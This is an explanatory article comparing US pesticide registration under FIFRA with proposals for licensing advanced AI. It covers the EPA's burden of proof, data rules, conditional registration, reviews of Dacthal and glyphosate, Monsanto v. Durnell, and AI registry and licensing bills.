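# Pesticide registration under FIFRA as a model for licensing AI

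## What premarket licensing is, and how pesticide law entered the AI debate

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) is the main United States law on the sale and use of pesticides. With minor exceptions, a company may not sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it for stated uses, and the company must supply the studies EPA uses to decide. This is a form of premarket licensing, which bars anyone from selling a product until a public authority has approved it. Similar rules apply to new medicines and airliners. Since 2023, legislators, company executives and academics have proposed premarket licensing for the most advanced AI models, and a few writers on AI policy have cited pesticide law in that debate.

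*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses a narrower term, "approval regulation", for mandatory testing combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. FIFRA fits that definition too, since research data must support each use that a registration covers.

Congress passed the first federal pesticide statute in 1910 to protect buyers from ineffective products and misleading labels. FIFRA, passed in 1947, kept largely to that purpose. It required makers to register their products with the Department of Agriculture and follow labelling rules, but it did not regulate how anyone used a pesticide. Congress all but rewrote the law in 1972, two years after the creation of EPA. According to EPA's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)*, an agency overview of the statute, the 1972 amendments shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer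 and authorised EPA to act against banned and unregistered products. Registration thus became a safety test that the manufacturer had to pass, 25 years after FIFRA was enacted. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 then set what the Environmental Law Institute (ELI) calls a single health-based standard for all pesticide residues in food. EPA must now find a reasonable certainty that residues will do no harm, taking account of children's greater susceptibility and of exposure from several sources at once.

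### Licensing and its alternatives

Several other kinds of rule also apply before or around the moment of sale, and people often confuse them with licensing.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry for AI, a central government database to which developers would report their most advanced models before releasing them to the public. Developers could release a model after filing the information, without needing an official's approval.

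Advance notification gives a government time to object. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals, a company must notify EPA before manufacturing a new chemical. Under the original 1976 Act, the company could start 90 days after giving notice unless EPA intervened. Since a 2016 amendment, EPA must make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture can begin. This brings the scheme close to licensing, although the Act still prescribes no standard set of safety tests for the notice.

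The European Union's AI Act uses conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, a class defined mainly by the system's purpose. The provider checks the system against the legal requirements, or in some cases has an accredited body check it, then declares that it conforms and puts it on sale. Public authorities supervise the market afterwards.

Liability requires no step before sale. Courts award damages if the product turns out to have hurt someone.

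The differences show up most clearly when information is missing. Suppose that nobody has studied whether a product causes harm over many years.

| Regime | Who may sell without the study | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket licensing (FIFRA) | Nobody, if the study is a condition of approval; EPA can register some products conditionally while data are outstanding | The applicant, who must produce the study |
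| Registry (AI proposals) | Any developer that has filed an entry, even one that reports no such study | The government, which must notice the gap and find another law under which to act |
| Advance notification (TSCA) | Under the 1976 rules, the manufacturer, after 90 days; since 2016, only after an EPA finding, which may come with restrictions | EPA, which must decide whether to demand tests or set limits |
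| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | The provider, unless the legal requirements call for the study | The provider, for the required checks; market authorities, for anything those checks miss |
| Liability after harm | Anyone | The injured person, who must sue and show what caused the injury |

A missing safety study tends to help the seller under liability, because a claimant has less evidence to prove causation, but it counts against the seller under licensing. One argument for putting this burden on the seller is that the maker is best placed to know a product's risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation between New Zealand and France, which noted that a party threatening irreversible damage may hold much of the information about the threat. The paper concludes that governments should not authorise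 AI products until their potential adverse effects are fully understood. Under FIFRA, EPA weighs a pesticide's risks against the benefits of its use and can allow its sale with much less than full understanding.

The main objection to licensing is that it keeps good products off the market, along with bad ones, until testing is finished. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a blog post, cites expert estimates that delays by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over beta-blockers and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. Another concern is competition. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) raises the question of whether a licensing scheme of the kind Microsoft lobbied for would bring stronger scrutiny or favour the companies already in the lead.

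### What AI writers take from pesticide law

Pesticides come up in the AI literature mostly in discussions of how long before release a government should become involved. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) ask this about internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model that it may never release. They look for industries in which the US government controls a dangerous product before it reaches the market, and give most attention to biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides.

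The pesticide precedent is the experimental use permit, which EPA requires for testing an unregistered pesticide outside the laboratory above a set scale. The applicant submits the results of any appropriate earlier tests of the pesticide's effects on the target organism, other plants and animals, and the wider environment. EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data fall short. Stix and colleagues infer that EPA oversees research and development before marketing, which is a little too broad because laboratory work and small field trials generally need no permit. The example is still enough for their argument, because it shows that a US regulator already controls some uses of a product that nobody is yet allowed to sell.

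Stix and colleagues adopt only part of this in their recommendations. They take from pesticide regulation the idea of testing for hazards before use and sharing the results with selected outsiders, including government agencies. Their limits on who may use a model come from the rules on test-marketing new chemicals, which require applicants to state the maximum number of people who will receive the substance. AI companies would not have to apply for a permit. Each company would evaluate its own model, and an oversight board would decide whether internal use could begin. In one version, the company appoints the board from independent experts. Stix and colleagues describe the scheme as company-led and say that government intervention may become necessary, but leave it outside their scope.

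McKernon and colleagues use pesticides as one precedent for deciding when developers should have to register an AI model. They note that drugs must be registered before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacturing begins, and nuclear facilities from the design phase onwards. In their view, all three are registered before they can harm the public. They propose public deployment as the trigger for registering AI models, and their long-term aim is to give regulators insight earlier than that.

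The pesticide example is slightly inaccurate. FIFRA requires a product to be registered before anyone distributes or sells it. The factory registers separately, and a company can lawfully make an unregistered pesticide for export if the foreign buyer acknowledges that it is unregistered. The product registration requirement therefore applies at the point of sale, which is closer to the trigger McKernon and colleagues recommend for now than to the earlier one the example is meant to illustrate.

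They describe a licensing scheme as one that takes effect before release and includes a means of removing a product that fails to meet the terms. They recommend keeping any such requirement out of the registry. They argue that safety testing for AI was still immature in 2024, so a licence would slow deployment while enforcing standards whose effects nobody understood well. Under the registry, a developer would report information such as the computing power and data used in training and any evaluations it had carried out, but would not have to carry out any particular evaluation. They allow that a registry could later become the foundation for a separate licensing system.

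*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) mentions pesticides more briefly, listing them with cars, medical devices and securities offerings as things that people must register. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who also co-wrote the registry report, argues that a government cannot regulate what it cannot see. Registration under her proposal again requires no standards or tests, only confidential disclosure to the government.

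"Registration" therefore means two different things here. In EPA's overview it means a licence, and all pesticides used in the country must be "registered (licensed)" by the agency. In the registry proposals it means an entry on a list. A pesticide maker with no safety data can expect a refusal, or at best a conditional registration while the data come in, whereas an AI developer with no safety data would complete its entry and the government would then know about the gap. Hadfield's list contains both kinds, because registering a securities offering essentially requires disclosure, while registering a pesticide requires approval. The proposal for AI is much closer to the securities rule.

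It does have one feature of a licence. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, so a government could quickly halt the model's deployment by suspending the registration. This would be a considerable power, but the government could use it only after the model's release and only after detecting a serious enough risk.

None of these three works sets out a licensing scheme for AI based on FIFRA, and two of them share an author, so they are weak evidence of a school of thought in AI policy based on pesticide law. Most licensing proposals cite the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme for AI and collects earlier calls for licensing from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley.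 *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) builds on that work and takes the FAA as its model. The FAA first approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves the manufacture of copies.

Pesticide law may be useful even to those who take the FDA as their starting point for regulating AI. AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that marketing a drug triggers FDA regulation, and suggests that restricting sale, as in some other industries, might be better for AI because limits on marketing raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment. FIFRA already restricts the sale of pesticides in this way.

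### US licensing proposals in December 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The executive order that followed in June relied on voluntary evaluation, but practice may be stricter than the order suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, some developers already face a form of approval, but unlike pesticide applicants, they have no published standard to meet.

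Senate negotiators spent September on a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies. They were also debating a role for the federal courts, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). This power to block is weaker than licensing because, on these accounts, a developer could release a model unless the government acted. If a study were missing, the government would have to act first.

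An earlier bill, S. 2938, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, comes closer to premarket licensing. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. However, a developer taking part in the programme would not need anyone's approval to deploy.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the proposal that most plainly includes premarket licensing. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems. In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise to pause development of advanced systems below that level until a new federal agency has clear rules and "model review processes" in place. Developers would then need federal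 approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, writes that companies would need a permit to work on advanced AI at all, and that the agency's secretary would set the threshold for "advanced" and have complete access to a company's digital and physical infrastructure. On that reading, the Act would require permission at a much earlier stage than FIFRA does.

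The ban may reach further than its title suggests, so it is uncertain how much would be left for the permits to cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes the bill's text as also outlawing any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors have said current models can do.

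None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Associated Press judged the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. It is still unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

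## What an applicant must prove before a pesticide is sold

EPA must register a pesticide once it has made four findings about it, and ordinarily may not do so before. They are in section 3(c)(5) of FIFRA, which the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* prints as 7 U.S.C. 136a(c)(5):

1. The product's composition supports the claims the company wants to make for it.
2. The label and the other required documents comply with the Act.
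3. The product will do its intended job without unreasonable adverse effects on the environment.
4. When people use it "in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice", it will not generally cause such effects.

The fourth finding covers more than use as directed. If growers routinely sprayed a product in stronger winds than its label allowed, a study that assumed perfect compliance would not settle whether the product met this requirement. The word "generally" limits the requirement, so rare or eccentric misuse need not block a registration.

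EPA's risk assessments stay closer to the label. According to EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, they look at the effects of "legal use", and it is illegal to use a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label. A 2020 federal appeals court ruling showed the limits of this approach. The court threw out the registrations of three dicamba weedkillers that farmers sprayed over growing soybeans and cotton, partly because EPA had ignored evidence that farmers could hardly follow the label's restrictions in full. Those registrations were conditional and had to meet a slightly different test, but the court's reasoning fits the fourth finding well.

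### Unreasonable adverse effects

U.S. Congress' *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (1947), as later amended, defines "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" in two parts. The first covers any risk to people or the environment that is unreasonable once EPA has weighed the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. EPA therefore has no fixed level of harm at which it must refuse registration, and it might accept a hazard in one use that it would reject in another. It considers who would use the product, how much the product would improve on existing methods of control, and whether label changes could reduce the risk.

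EPA weighs a pesticide's benefits only to decide whether they justify its risks. It may not refuse a pesticide because it is unnecessary, and if two products meet the standard, it may not register one in preference to the other.

The second part of the definition covers residues in food, where the health-only standard of 1996 applies. EPA does not consider benefits when it decides whether a residue is safe, so a larger harvest cannot justify an unsafe residue. It also does not consider benefits when it assesses effects under the Endangered Species Act. For a pesticide used on food crops, EPA weighs risks against benefits mainly for other harms, such as those to farm workers and to wildlife that is not endangered.

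### Proof that the product works

The paragraph of the statute that contains the first finding also lets EPA waive the proof of efficacy that the finding seems to require. EPA can then register a product without deciding whether its composition supports its claims, and it uses this power widely. Under EPA's regulations, a company must still make sure that its product works, but it generally has to submit the evidence only if the product claims to control a threat to public health, such as disease-carrying insects or bacteria on hospital surfaces, though EPA can ask for the evidence in other cases. The distinction makes some sense, because a hospital cannot see whether a disinfectant has worked the way a farmer can see whether weeds have died.

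Drug law is much stricter about effectiveness. Since 1962 the FDA has had to refuse a new drug unless the company supplies "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that it works.

When EPA weighs risks against benefits, the waiver allows it to count the expected improvement in crop production as a benefit without having reviewed a full set of efficacy trials. The evidence on benefits may therefore be thinner than the evidence on risks.

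### Field tests before registration

A company needs data on how its product behaves outdoors before it can complete an application. An experimental use permit under section 5 of FIFRA lets it supply and use the unregistered product on a limited basis to collect them. EPA's *PRIA 5 Interpretations* (2024) describes one such permit, for antimicrobial products, as covering use under "controlled, field or actual use conditions". EPA can revoke a permit if the company breaks its terms or if the terms prove too weak to prevent unreasonable adverse effects.

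Under the exemption for early research at 40 CFR 172.3, EPA presumes that a company needs no permit for tests in a laboratory or greenhouse, or for a small field trial meant only to establish the substance's value or properties. On land the limit is 10 acres in total for each target pest, and on water it is one acre of surface. The company must destroy any food crops from the trial or feed them only to experimental animals, unless EPA has already set a residue limit that covers them.

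Above those limits, a permit can be expensive and slow to get. For a company with a pesticide registered for outdoor non-food use, the fee for a permit to test it on a food crop for the first time was $397,680 in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and EPA had 21 months to decide, according to its *PRIA Fee Category Table*.

### A new ingredient for a food crop

Suppose that a company has a new active ingredient and wants to sell it for use on maize. It must submit more than 200 studies, according to AAPCO's *Registrations* (2026), a set of slides that gives the industry's view of the process. They cover:

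- toxicity to humans, from short-term poisoning to cancer and effects on reproduction;
- residues in the crop;
- what happens to the substance in soil and water;
- effects on fish, birds, insects and plants that are not the target.

The application also contains the complete formula, a draft label, a document on benefits, and a petition for a tolerance, the maximum residue EPA will allow in food.

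The Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA), first passed in 2004, sets the fees and deadlines. For a new food-use ingredient, EPA's *R010 PRIA Fee Category* lists a fee of $1,133,324 and a decision time of 36 months in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which ran through 30 September 2026. According to PolicyRisk, the law provides for a further 5% increase from October, which would raise the fee to about $1.19 million. The fee covers up to five products, and qualifying small businesses pay half or a quarter of it.

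Within 21 days, EPA checks that the application is complete. It then conducts a technical screen to establish whether the data are accurate and consistent with the proposed label. The public has 30 days to comment on the application. Contractors write the first evaluations of the studies, and EPA's scientists use these to identify the relevant harmful effects, estimate how much of the substance people and wildlife would encounter, and write the risk assessments. Other scientists, generally within EPA, review the assessments.

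EPA's registration staff then decide whether the risks are acceptable, with or without changes to the label. Four weeks before the deadline they tell the company which changes it must make. The company can accept them, ask for up to 30 days to reach agreement, or withdraw. The public gets another 30 days to comment on the proposed decision, and EPA publishes the tolerance as a regulation. The industry slides put the whole process at 20 to 25 months "if all goes well", but their example uses an older fee and deadline.

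EPA often misses the deadlines. In fiscal year 2025 it finished 83% of its decisions on conventional pesticides late, according to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026). The figures for new food-use ingredients come from that document and from EPA's *FY24 PRIA Annual Report* (2025):

| Type of decision | Fiscal year | Decisions | Days allowed | Average days taken |
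|---|---|---|---|---|
| New food-use ingredient, ordinary | 2024 | 1 | 730 | 680 |
| New food-use ingredient, ordinary | 2025 | None listed | – | – |
| New food-use ingredient, reduced risk | 2025 | 8 | 548 | 1,509 |
| New use of a registered ingredient (category R170) | 2025 | 29 | 475 | 875 |

The single ordinary case finished on time, but one case is weak evidence. At the end of both years, 26 ordinary decisions were pending. The reduced-risk route is meant to speed up decisions on products expected to be safer than existing ones, but its decisions in 2025 took more than four years on average.

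EPA had 1,247 fee-paying applications in its backlog at the end of fiscal year 2025, or 2,310 pending, counting each required decision separately. About half of the 2,310 were for new products, which EPA counts separately from new active ingredients. About 80 applications for new ingredients and new uses were waiting, according to Agri-Pulse's *Ag industry pushes EPA to approve pesticides waiting in the wings*. Alex Dunn, president of the manufacturers' association CropLife America, says in DTN's *Into the Weeds on Pesticide Regulations* (2026) that Brazil sometimes approves a product in 18 months that could be at EPA for three years or longer.

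Shortages of money and staff explain part of the delay. Congress gave the pesticide programme about $138 million in fiscal year 2025, less than the $166 million assumed in the fee law. The programme's staff fell from 761 full-time posts in 2004 to 553 in 2025. CropLife also blames new requirements in the review. Some delayed registrations moved forward in mid-2026, according to the Agricultural Retailers Association's *ARA Commends EPA for Advancing Long-Delayed Crop Protection Registrations* (2026), but state regulators still had to approve the products before anyone could use them.

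Delay harms the applicant most directly, since a missed deadline does not give it permission to sell. Formal refusals are very rare. In fiscal year 2025 EPA denied none of the fee-paying applications. It issued "do not grant" letters for 18, which stopped the clock but left the applications open, and at least 14 of those letters concerned missing or deficient data. Companies withdrew another 106 applications. A low refusal rate is a poor measure of how demanding the review is, because a company with weak evidence will usually do more work or give up.

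### Who may use the data

Within 30 days of registering a pesticide, EPA must make the supporting data public, apart from trade secrets and other protected information. Without some protection for the first company, a competitor could wait for it to pay for 200 studies and then cite them in its own application.

The U.S. Code gives the first company ten years of exclusive use of its data, starting when EPA first registers the ingredient. During that time, EPA generally may not use the data to support anyone else's application without the company's written permission. The company can gain an extra year for every three minor uses it registers, such as use on crops grown on small acreages, up to three years.

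For 15 years after a company submits a study, a later applicant can rely on it without permission if it offers to pay, unless the study is still under exclusive use. The two companies have 90 days to agree on a price, after which either can demand binding arbitration. EPA does not delay the new registration during the dispute, but it must deny or cancel it if the later applicant refuses to take part or to honour the result. Once the 15 years and any exclusive use have ended, the data are free to use.

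The two periods start at different times, so a slow review changes the value of the data. If a company submitted its studies in January 2020 and EPA registered the ingredient in January 2024, exclusive use would last until January 2034 and the right to payment until January 2035. Competitors would then have one year in which they could enter the market by paying for the data, and a quicker review would have made that period longer.

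A later applicant can meet its burden of proof with evidence that someone else produced. It pays a share of the cost of producing it, and nobody has to repeat the tests.

### Selling before the data are complete

Conditional registration is the main exception to the rule that a missing study counts against the seller. Congress created it in 1978 to fix a problem that the 1972 safety test had caused. EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* explains that data requirements grew as science advanced, so EPA had to refuse a new product for lacking a study while an identical older product without that study stayed on sale.

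Section 3(c)(7) now allows conditional registration in three situations:

- **A copy or near-copy of a registered product.** EPA must find that approval would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable adverse effects. The company must supply the missing data when makers of the existing product have to.
- **A new use of a registered product.** The same test on added risk applies, and the company must already have satisfactory data on the new use itself.
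- **A new active ingredient.** The data must be missing because EPA imposed the requirement too recently for the company to have met it. EPA must also find that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable adverse effects and is in the public interest.

The exception does little to weaken the applicant's burden of proof for copies, because refusing a copy would leave the older product on the market with the same gap in its data. A new ingredient is a harder case, because EPA has to predict, without a study it has decided it needs, that the ingredient will do no unreasonable harm. EPA then has to get the study from a company that already has its licence.

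In *Pesticides* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA tracked conditional registrations poorly and could not say how many it had granted. Staff could not change a product's status in EPA's database once the company had met the conditions, and they had marked registrations "conditional" in cases the statute did not cover, such as a required label change. Companies typically had one to four years to supply missing data, but EPA had no reliable way to tell whether they had done so. Products could therefore stay on sale for years without EPA receiving or reviewing the studies.

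GAO first raised the record-keeping problem in 1986, according to *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess* that the failures went beyond record-keeping. It cited poor follow-up on foramsulfuron and acetamiprid, two pesticides in GAO's audit, and said its own case studies of clothianidin and nanosilver showed EPA letting products onto the market improperly.

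EPA replied that the poor records had not affected the safety of its decisions. It went back through its conditional registrations of new ingredients and found that the vast majority of companies had submitted the data and that it had finished reviewing them. This is reassuring about most of the products, but EPA was checking its own work, and only after outsiders had complained.

EPA has since trained its staff and introduced new tracking codes, as its *Conditional Registration* (2014) describes. By June 2024, according to GAO's update on its recommendations, EPA had an automated system for tracking the conditions and had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients. It still uses conditional registration for new products and new uses. The law continues to allow EPA to register new active ingredients conditionally, so the agency could resume doing so.

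### Studies that the applicant pays for

A second weakness of placing the burden of proof on the applicant is that the company with most to gain from a registration also chooses and pays the laboratory. This went badly wrong in the 1970s at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a contractor near Chicago that carried out perhaps a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 an FDA scientist noticed implausible results in one of its rat studies. Inspectors then found invented data and discovered that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it. Some animals had decomposed too far to examine.

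Regulators had relied on the laboratory's work for many pesticides. When they had its longer-term studies audited, more than two-thirds proved invalid. A jury convicted three former laboratory officials of fraud in 1983. Many of the pesticides stayed on sale while their makers repeated the tests, so the public bore the risk of the missing evidence for several years, even though the law put the burden of proof on the companies.

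FDA issued rules on good laboratory practice in 1978. EPA issued its own for pesticide studies in 1983 and extended them to field studies in 1989. EPA's rules require a laboratory to follow a written protocol, name one person responsible for each study, and keep the raw data and specimens. A quality assurance unit that is independent of the study must check the work. The applicant must state whether each study complied, and EPA can inspect the laboratory, audit the study and reject the results.

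Under a definition that Congress later added to FIFRA, a data requirement is still outstanding if EPA decides that the study submitted to meet it is invalid, incomplete or inadequate. EPA must look at the study's protocol and the records of how the laboratory did the work, as well as the results.

These rules make fraud harder to commit and easier to trace, but the company still chooses the laboratory, and how well the rules work depends on EPA's checks. GAO later found that EPA rarely used laboratory inspection results when first deciding whether to register a pesticide, although it sometimes used them when re-examining one. EPA still catches bad data by other means. In fiscal year 2024 it sent about 60 "do not grant" letters, more than 40 of which cited doubts about the validity of the company's data.

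## What a registration controls after the product is on sale

A pesticide registration restricts the product's users as well as the company that sells it. These restrictions appear on the label, which EPA approves together with the product. A farmer who exceeds the stated dose, or sprays a crop that the label does not list, breaks federal law. But users may generally apply less than the stated dose, or treat a pest that the label does not name, if the label lists the crop and does not forbid the change.

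States do most of the enforcement. A farmer who breaks the label's rules usually gets a written warning before any civil fine, but a commercial applicator can be fined for a first offence. Inspectors cannot watch most spraying, and some instructions, like those for dicamba, are hard to follow in full.

EPA also limits who may use more dangerous products. It must classify a pesticide for restricted use if the label alone might not prevent unreasonable adverse effects, including injury to the person applying it. Only a certified applicator, or someone working under one, may then use the product. States run the certification schemes under plans that EPA approves, and dealers must keep records of their sales. EPA can also set stricter limits for a single product. Paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill a person who swallows a small amount, may be used only by certified applicators, not by people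 working under them.

In a separate opinion in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about cancer warnings on a weedkiller, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Congress probably has no power to control how people use pesticides in their own backyards. No other justice joined that opinion.

### How EPA reopens a decision

While a product is registered, its maker must tell EPA of any new facts about unreasonable adverse effects. EPA can also reopen its decision in several ways, which differ in what happens to sales in the meantime.

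| Tool | When EPA can use it | Sales in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Data call-in | EPA decides that it needs more data to keep the product registered | Continue, unless EPA suspends the registration because the data have not arrived |
| Registration review | At least once every 15 years | Continue, even if the review is late |
| Cancellation | The product or its label appears not to comply with FIFRA | Continue until any hearing is over |
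| Suspension | The product is an imminent hazard and cancellation would take too long | Continue until the suspension order, which may follow a quick hearing |
| Emergency suspension | The hazard is too urgent even for that hearing | Stop at once |

Paraquat is a recent example of a data call-in. *AAPCO Meeting* (Messina, 2026), a set of slides by the director of EPA's pesticide office, records that in November 2025 the agency updated its review of whether paraquat evaporates from treated fields, and then ordered the manufacturers to supply more data. Farmers could keep using paraquat while the manufacturers supplied it.

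EPA can also put an expiry date on a registration. In February 2026 it approved three dicamba products for only two growing seasons, so the companies will need its approval again to sell them after that.

A company can demand a hearing if EPA wants to cancel its registration. Under EPA's rules, the agency must first present evidence that makes an affirmative case for cancellation. The company still has the burden of persuasion, even though its product is already on sale, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

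The company still has a practical advantage, because it can usually keep selling the product until the hearing ends. EPA has to spend staff time building a case, and it often prefers to negotiate label changes or a voluntary cancellation. Even after EPA cancels a registration, it can allow people to sell and use up existing stocks.

### Eleven years to stop Dacthal

The weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, shows how much time a company can gain by not supplying data. Farmers used it mainly on vegetables such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. In January 2013 EPA issued a data call-in requiring the manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies by January 2016. One was to examine how DCPA affected the thyroid in adults and in the young before and after birth.

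AMVAC submitted some of the required data over the following years, but EPA found several of the submissions inadequate, and AMVAC did not submit the thyroid study. In April 2022, more than six years after the deadline, EPA gave notice that it intended to suspend the registration of the concentrated ingredient from which AMVAC made its products. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study that August. It also contested the suspension. FIFRA limits such a hearing mainly to whether the company failed to do what EPA had asked, and allows 75 days for it, but the suspension did not take effect until August 2023. EPA lifted it three months later, after AMVAC had supplied enough of the other missing data.

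By then EPA had interpreted the thyroid study. Its May 2023 risk assessment found that pregnant women handling DCPA could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the level EPA considered safe for their unborn babies. Low thyroid hormone levels in the womb can lead to low birth weight and impaired brain development. AMVAC gave up the turf uses of DCPA in December 2023 but kept the crop uses. EPA warned farmworkers in April 2024, and on 6 August 2024 it issued an emergency suspension, its first in almost 40 years. It cancelled the remaining registrations that October. EPA then closed its review of DCPA because no US registrations were left, according to a notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *EPA Closes Pesticide Cases Involving Jojoba Oil and Calcium Lactate* (2025).

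The emergency power worked as soon as EPA used it, but that was eleven and a half years after the data call-in. EPA waited about nine and a half years for the crucial study, then spent two more assessing the result and trying lesser measures. AMVAC had little reason to hurry because it could keep selling DCPA without the study, whereas a company new to the market would have needed the study before it could start selling.

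### Late reviews

Registration review is meant to catch problems that nobody has raised through a data call-in or a petition. EPA says annual fees on products on the market pay for much of the work. Congress gave the agency until 1 October 2022 to review 726 groups of pesticides, or "cases", registered before October 2007, and later extended the deadline by four years.

EPA (2023) counted 789 cases due by 1 October 2026, including some newer cases. By April 2023 the agency had issued final decisions in 20% of them and interim decisions in another 57%. An interim decision can impose new restrictions before work such as the endangered species assessment is finished. EPA blamed the delays on emergency work during the COVID-19 pandemic, late data from companies, litigation and the complexity of the remaining cases.

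EPA probably fell far short of its target for final decisions by the 2026 deadline, though it is unclear how many it had issued by then. In April 2023 it needed about 630 more in three and a half years, or roughly 180 a year. Its goals for fiscal year 2025 were seven interim decisions and one final decision (Messina, 2025). It issued at least two final decisions that year, which exceeded its goal but was still far below the pace it needed. Some decisions came at the last moment, such as the one on 4-CPA, a growth regulator for mung bean sprouts, which EPA released on 28 September 2026 (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*).

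A company loses nothing when a review is late. EPA (2022) confirmed before the original deadline that pesticides without a finished review could stay on the market. These delays matter because, by April 2023, reviews had led EPA to cancel some or all uses in more than 15% of the 789 cases.

### Glyphosate and cancer

The review of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, is one of the overdue reviews. EPA first registered glyphosate in 1974. An EPA panel classed it as a possible human carcinogen in 1985, but in 1991 the agency concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people and has held that view since. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have reached similar conclusions.

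The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, disagreed with EPA in 2015 and classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, while EPA assesses whether it is likely to do so at the doses people encounter.

EPA reviewed the question again and reached the same conclusion in a 2020 interim decision. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the human health part of that decision. The court held that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its cancer finding and had departed from its own guidelines for assessing cancer risk. The ruling did not establish that glyphosate causes cancer, and the product stayed on sale with the same label.

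The evidence weakened further in late 2025, when the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted an influential 2000 review by Williams, Kroes and Munro, which had found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The journal's editor cited signs that Monsanto employees had helped write the review without acknowledgement, and noted that its conclusions on cancer relied on the company's unpublished studies. EPA said it had never based its conclusions on the article. The retraction is therefore better evidence of how the published literature was produced than of whether EPA is right.

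EPA is now redoing its assessment. In August 2026 it asked the public whether its search of the published research was complete, and it planned to finish the new health assessment late that year (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*). In September it made an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services to widen the evidence available to the review (EPA, 2026).

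### Monsanto v. Durnell

Thousands of people with cancer sued Monsanto, now a subsidiary of Bayer, without waiting for EPA. One of them, John Durnell, had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label had no cancer warning.

On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. FIFRA bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides agreed that a duty enforced through a lawsuit counts as a state requirement, so they disputed what the federal requirement was.

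Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found the federal requirement in the label that EPA approved. Before registering a pesticide, EPA must decide that the label contains every necessary warning. Its regulations then require the manufacturer to use that label until the agency approves or requires a change. Federal law therefore required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning, and Durnell's claim would have required it to add one. Kavanaugh relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court read a nearly identical clause on medical devices the same way.

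Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the federal requirement was FIFRA's general ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include any that lack a necessary warning. In her view, Missouri law added nothing to that ban because it required the same thing. She thought an approved label could not settle whether a warning was missing, because under FIFRA registration is only preliminary evidence of compliance and is no defence to an offence under the Act. Kavanaugh answered that this provision concerns EPA enforcement and is irrelevant to state lawsuits.

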